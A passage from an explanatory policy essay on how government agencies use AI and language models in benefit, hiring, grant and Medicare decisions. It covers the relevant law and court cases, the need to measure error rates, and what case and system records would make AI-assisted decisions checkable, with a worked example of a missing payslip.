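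The clearest official interpretation comes from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring. In August 2026, it told agencies how to apply M-25-21 to job applications. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, AI that extracts and summarises an applicant's information is not a principal basis for the decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record. If the official approves the output without that review, the use is high-impact.

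OPM wrote its guidance to encourage wider use of AI, but the test also works well for incomplete files. If a benefits agency adopted it, adjudicators would have to open the original file in every case and could find pages that the software had cut. The agency would also need evidence that they had opened the file. That evidence may not survive, because NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lets agencies destroy some intermediate AI records once they have created the next record.

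OPM's treatment of completeness checks is less helpful. According to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*, a tool that checks whether a staffing file is complete is generally not high-impact if it is not the basis for approving, delaying or rejecting a selection. A tool that automatically puts an incomplete case on hold could therefore need more safeguards than one that reports the gap to an official, who may ignore it. This has some logic, because a needless delay can also cause harm.

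The EU AI Act has its own exception in Article 6, which exempts a system on the high-risk list from the duties if it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment, and does not materially influence the outcome. The Act's introduction lists converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a procedural task. Extracting income from a payslip fits that description, but a tool that records a blank as $0 can determine the outcome. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, and automatically evaluating a person's finances may well count as profiling. A provider that claims the exception must document its reasons.

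The EU's Court of Justice took a firmer approach to the GDPR in the *SCHUFA* case of 2023. A German company produced credit scores, which banks used when deciding whether to lend. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people would lose their protection whenever one organisation calculated the score and another refused the loan. A benefits agency that almost always follows a model's recommendation would face the same argument.

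EU data protection authorities add in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who reads only a truncated summary would not meet that standard. UK law similarly refers to "meaningful human involvement", which the government can define further by regulation.

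A finding that no decision was made can also hurt the person affected. In the Australian case *Pintarich* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a letter, produced from a computer template, that seemed to waive most of the interest he owed. A majority of the Federal Court's appeal bench held that the tax office had made no decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one, so he could not hold the office to the letter. In the US humanities grants case, by contrast, the judge treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own.

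### Measured performance as a test of fairness

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's property, which includes benefits they are entitled to, without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state could end welfare payments. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have weighed three factors to decide how much process a person is owed:

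1. the person's interest in the benefit
2. the risk of a wrongful loss under the current procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Ho and colleagues base their main argument on the second factor. An agency that has never measured its system's error rate does not know the risk of a wrongful loss, so neither the agency nor a court can weigh that risk properly. They conclude that adopting AI without evaluation probably violates due process when the system meaningfully affects benefits. They also think that adopting it this way is probably "arbitrary and capricious", because the agency has not examined the relevant evidence. They want agencies to compare each system with the staff it would assist or replace, test more thoroughly when more is at stake, and keep measuring after launch.

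Wisconsin's experience supports continuing to measure error rates. During the pandemic, the state used a predictive tool, not a language model, to remove holds on unemployment claims. The tool's projected weekly error rate ranged from 5.5% to 26.8% over six months, so a single test in a good week would have greatly understated it. State auditors wanted ongoing tests, but the agency considered its initial testing sufficient.

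The US tax agency, the IRS, shows that a large agency can do this work. Auditors began testing the advice on its telephone helpline in the 1970s, and the IRS started its own programme of test calls in 1988. When it later tried software that guided staff through questions for taxpayers, early results suggested that accuracy had improved by 21%. Auditors then found that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The Office of Management and Budget refused further funding until the IRS had done more tests.

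Lawsuits have been a less reliable way to improve systems. In the federal case over MiDAS, Michigan's fraud detection system, an appeals court ruled in 2023 that the officials were immune from the remaining claims. The decision depended largely on the notices people had received, not on whether the system could detect fraud. A more useful case came from Missouri, where understaffed SNAP offices had denied applicants who could not get through for an interview. The judge ordered the agency to report its call waiting times and how many denials resulted from missed interviews. AI did not cause those denials, so keeping an older system is not necessarily fairer.

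Ho and colleagues concede that no existing law contains an explicit, binding requirement to evaluate AI this way. Courts are also reluctant to tell agencies which studies to conduct. A strict rule for AI alone could discourage agencies from replacing a worse manual process whose errors nobody counts.

A more basic objection is that averages do not protect an individual. Suppose staff decide 10,000 claims and get 10% wrong, while a new system gets only 5% wrong. The number of errors falls from 1,000 to 500. But if 480 of those 500 errors affect a group of 600 claimants who are paid in cash and have no payslips, the error rate for that group is

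480 ÷ 600 = 80%

If staff had been wrong about 10% of this group, the new system would halve errors overall but make them eight times as common for these claimants. Publishing error rates by group would show this, and Ho and colleagues recommend breaking results down.

Even good results for every group would not justify a particular denial, because figures about other tenants are not evidence about Ms Ortiz's heating. Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar whom Ho and colleagues cite, argued that focusing narrowly on accuracy neglects values such as dignity. A person can reasonably want the chance to explain her circumstances even if doing so would rarely change the result.

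*Mathews* only partly supports the objection. The Supreme Court reasoned that procedures should reflect the risk of error in most cases, not in rare exceptions. Error rates are therefore relevant to whether an agency may use a system at all, but they cannot replace the evidence and reasons for an individual decision.

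## What records make a decision checkable

An official decision normally comes with written reasons, which people can dispute. When officials wrote every letter themselves, a detailed explanation was at least weak evidence that someone had opened the file. But a language model can write equally fluent reasons whether it has the complete file or only the first page.

Suppose a model recommends a grant because "income averages $1,875 a month, below the limit". It could write the same sentence even if a payslip were missing. A reader can tell whether any are missing only by comparing the payslips the model received with those the rule requires.

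Stated reasons can also lead a person to contest the wrong issue. DOGE staff told humanities grant holders, among other things, that their grants materially failed to comply with the grant agreement. McMahon found that the terminations did not rest on any such findings about individual recipients. A grantee who responded to that stated reason would have defended her compliance, which nobody had examined.

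### How outsiders found out

A leak revealed the use of AI in the VA's contract review. *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes how a source gave the reporter Vernal Coleman internal documents, including a memo on automating the choice of contracts. The reporters later obtained the code and some of its first results on an SD card. They looked up flagged contracts on public websites to see which the VA had cancelled, then tried to speak to people who knew what the work involved.

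Sahil Lavingia had put a version of the script online in late March 2025, so anyone could have read the prompts. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* shows that a comment in the code explained why the script shortened the contract text, which was to stay within the model's limits. The prompt told the model to write "Not found" for any missing detail, but only the results showed that it had flagged the ceiling-lift contract with every field blank. Lavingia himself had to explain why he had used an older model, and he agreed to discuss the tool on the record only after DOGE dismissed him in May.

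The humanities grantees needed a court order to get more than the 27 documents the government first produced as the record of its decision. None of those documents mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT, and Judge McMahon held in December 2025 that they did not show who had selected the grants, by what criteria or from what information. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. McMahon found that it had not searched in good faith the first time, and that the court had received false assurances that the record was complete.

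The plaintiffs published a selection of exhibits in March 2026, eleven months after the terminations. ACLS (2026) lists 39, including a spreadsheet of the 1,162 grant descriptions that Justin Fox submitted to ChatGPT. The prompt given there has an extra instruction not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". The instruction removed a clue that ChatGPT had read only a description, though Fox may just have wanted shorter answers. ChatGPT did not always comply; its answer about the history of plastics begins "Yes. This description highlights".

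Another exhibit shows why a record should give the source of every entry. According to ACLS, agency staff had flagged some grants as at risk of promoting DEI, and Fox marked all of them as involving DEI. A "Yes" in the combined list could therefore come from ChatGPT or from a staff rating that Fox converted. ACLS also reports the plaintiffs' allegation that officials conducted business on Signal, a messaging app, with messages set to delete automatically, so some of the discussion behind the list may be lost.

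EFF, a digital-rights group, sued for records of WISeR, Medicare's AI-assisted review of treatment requests. EFF's *FOIA Request* (2026), dated 29 January, asked for contracts and any tests for accuracy, bias, explainability and hallucinations. The Medicare agency (CMS) acknowledged the request in February but had released nothing when EFF sued in March, according to Healthcare Dive's account of the complaint. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the programme, reports in *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used to Deny Medicare Patients Care* that CMS had also declined requests from Congress to publish the contracts.

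By September 2026 the lawsuit had given EFF about 1,000 pages, including the agreements with all six companies and the rules for auditing them. Status reports show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them denied more than it approved. EFF still considers important questions about the AI systems unanswered. A count of denials cannot show whether a company had a patient's full file or what its software recommended. CMS maintains that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, according to *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring. An outsider would need the individual case records to see what those clinicians had read.

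Michigan Public reports that the ACLU learned of Michigan's AI check on food assistance payments through an official's testimony to a state Senate subcommittee.

### The record for each case

A case record should let someone who was not involved work out what the model received and what people did with its answer. It needs:

- every document the agency held, with its date and number of pages
- the documents and pages the model actually read, and any text the software cut
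- each fact the rule requires, marked present, absent or unknown, with the page that supports the mark and a note of any conflicting evidence
- every request for information, and the answer
- the versions of the model, the prompt and the rule
- the model's unedited output
- the reviewer's changes and the reasons for them
- the final decision, its date and the official responsible.

The software that assembles the prompt should list the pages it sent, since a model asked to list them afterwards might include a document it never received. The agency must also save the output, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently on another day, and suppliers withdraw old versions.

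The entries also have to date from the time of the decision. US courts judge an agency's action on the grounds it gave at the time, as McMahon points out, so a court may give little weight to a justification that staff wrote after a complaint.

### A claim with a missing payslip

Mr Novak, an invented applicant, claims the same heating allowance as Ms Ortiz, which has an income limit of $2,000 a month. Suppose the city averages his income over September, October and November, but he sends no payslip for October.

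| Entry | Mr Novak's claim |
|---|---|
| Documents held | Application form (2 pages), lease (12), gas bill (1), payslips for September and November (1 each) |
| Documents read | Everything except pages 9–12 of the lease, which the software cut |
| Lives in the city | Present: lease, page 1 |
| Pays for heating | Present: gas bill in his name |
| September earnings | Present: $1,900, payslip |
| October earnings | Unknown: no payslip in the file |
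| November earnings | Present: $1,850, payslip |
| Versions | Model 3.2, prompt 14, rule in force from 1 September |
| Model's output | "Grant. Income averages $1,875 a month, below the limit." |
| Reviewer's change, 3 December | From "grant" to "ask", because October could put him over the limit. Read pages 9–12 of the lease and found nothing that contradicts the gas bill |
| Request sent, 3 December | October payslip, by 17 December |
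| Answer received, 9 December | Payslip for $2,400, including overtime |
| Final decision, 10 December | Deny, because his average was $2,050. Decided by officer 27 |

The model averaged the two payslips it had:

($1,900 + $1,850) ÷ 2 = $1,875

For a three-month average below $2,000, his total had to be below $6,000. He therefore qualified only if he earned less than

$6,000 − $1,900 − $1,850 = $2,250

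in October. The missing payslip could change the outcome, so the reviewer was right to ask for it. With the October figure, the average is

($1,900 + $2,400 + $1,850) ÷ 3 = $2,050

Without the request, the city would have paid Mr Novak and might later have reclaimed the money. The record also helps him if the decision is wrong. For example, if the $2,400 included reimbursed travel expenses, he would know which figure to dispute.

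Different people can use different parts of the record. The record listed the four pages of the lease that the model had missed, so the reviewer did not have to reread the rest. An auditor who finds 50 similar cases can tell the developers that the model averages the remaining payslips when one is missing. If the city had saved only the final decision, which the reviewer had corrected, the auditor could not have seen this fault.

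### The record for the system

Some facts, such as the tool's purpose and test results, are the same for every claim. The agency can keep these in one document and update it when the system changes. The entries below are for the same invented allowance.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Mark the required facts, then recommend a grant or a request for information |
| Excluded uses | Recommending denials, detecting fraud, and any document over eight pages unless a person reads the rest |
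| Tests on incomplete files | Decided 6 of 300 too early (2%); deferred needlessly on 24 of 300 complete files (8%) |
| Known failures | Averages the remaining payslips when one is missing; misreads some handwritten dates |
| Changes | Model 3.2 replaced 3.1 on 1 October, after a full retest |
| Supplier's duties | Give 30 days' notice of a new version, keep logs, hand over test results and allow the city to publish them |
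| Suspend use if | A retest finds more than 3% premature decisions, or the software cuts text without recording it |
| During a suspension | Staff handle claims without the tool |

The excluded uses matter most when someone wants to use an existing tool for a new purpose. A system that the city tested for requesting payslips has not passed any test for accusing people of fraud, even if it reads the same documents.

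WISeR shows why known failures need consequences. About a month before the launch, one of the companies, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software would start without some functions and without full testing. CMS kept the launch date. Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. This would prevent wrongful denials, but nobody would review the requests. According to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026), technology executives serving other states said they were still adding features in the spring. If CMS had set a minimum test result in advance, it would have had to justify launching without that result.

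The contract determines whether the agency can enforce any of this. CMS has some leverage, since its agreements set out grounds for corrective measures, and it asked four of the six companies for information or corrective action plans. But the companies earn money from requests they deny, unless an appeal reverses the denial, and low quality scores reduce their payments by only 5–10%. Those terms could discourage a company from requesting a missing document that would support approval. An agency could pay the same for a company's justified request for information as for a denial, and deduct more for a premature decision.

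### What the published templates record

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, one of the most detailed official forms, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to update their published assessments when a system's functions or scope change. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) lists employment, transport, veterans' and police bodies among those that have assessed their systems.

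| Template | Closest entry to missing data | What a reader still cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian impact assessment | Whether the department manages the risk of outdated or unreliable data | Which facts were unknown in a particular case |
| UK transparency record | How complete and representative the development data are | Whether the tool received a particular person's full file |
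| US federal inventory | Whether the agency has tested a high-impact use | How often the use decides too early on incomplete files |

The Canadian form also covers several entries in the case record. Departments report whether an audit trail identifies the system version behind each decision and whether they log staff overrides. A department that answers "yes" commits to keeping these records, but the published assessment does not contain them. In 2023 consultation slides, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed measures for tracing and retaining the data these systems use, which would bring the Canadian rules closer to requiring a record for each case.

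Canada's immigration department has published an assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications. The system, an older predictive one rather than a language model, can approve the eligibility part of straightforward applications, while officers decide on refusals. Readers can learn from the assessment how the department uses the system, but an applicant cannot learn from it whether an officer saw her bank statement.

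The UK template covers the data used to develop a tool separately from the data the tool processes in operation, and its question about completeness applies to the development data. An agency that uses a ready-made language model in a benefits tool may know little about that data but a lot about the files it sends to the tool. The more useful question would be how the tool handles a claim with a missing document.

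US inventory entries mostly record whether an agency has completed a step, such as an independent review. Even a perfect entry can come too late to help. DOGE staff used the contract script in March 2025, but agencies published their 2025 inventories around the start of 2026, long after the VA had cancelled contracts.

Agencies could close much of this gap by adding three items to the existing forms: the largest file the system can read in full, what it does when a required fact is unknown, and its error rates on complete and incomplete files. None of these would reveal anything about an individual.

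### What the records cost

Storage is a small part of the cost. A 30-page file with 3,000 characters per page takes up about 90 kilobytes as plain text, so saving the prompts for 100,000 claims would take about 9 gigabytes. Scanned pages are much larger, but the agency already keeps those.

Privacy is a bigger problem, because each saved prompt is another copy of someone's payslips or medical notes, sometimes on a supplier's computers. The record can instead refer to a page in the original file and quote only the few words that establish a fact. The agency then has to keep that version of the page for as long as it keeps the record, because no one could check the decision against a lease that had since been replaced. It should delete both once the periods for appeals and audits have ended. Claimants need access to their own record, but the public needs only the system record.

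Publishing prompts can also help people game a system. ProPublica reports that after Lavingia posted his script, VA contractors wrote to ask him how to keep their contracts or why they had lost them. A contractor who read the script could add "direct patient care" to the first page. A benefits agency that wants to keep some fraud checks confidential can still publish how its system treats missing documents, because honest applicants need that information and it is of little use for fraud.

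Software can fill in most of the case record, but reviewers must write their own reasons. If this takes two minutes per claim, an agency that handles 100,000 claims a year needs about 3,300 hours of reviewers' time, or roughly two full-time jobs. It could save some of that time by requiring a written reason only when the reviewer changes the model's output or approves it despite an unknown fact.

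Staff under pressure may also fill in the forms without thinking, and a longer form makes this more likely. A reviewer can paste "file checked, agree with recommendation" into every case, and a department can answer 106 questions before launch and never look at the answers again. To test the records, an agency could give 50 of them each quarter to an adjudicator who has not seen the cases and ask which facts each decision relied on and which were missing. If the adjudicator cannot tell, the agency should change the form. It should also assign every known failure to a named official with a deadline, so that a warning does not lapse as the VA analyst's did in 2020.
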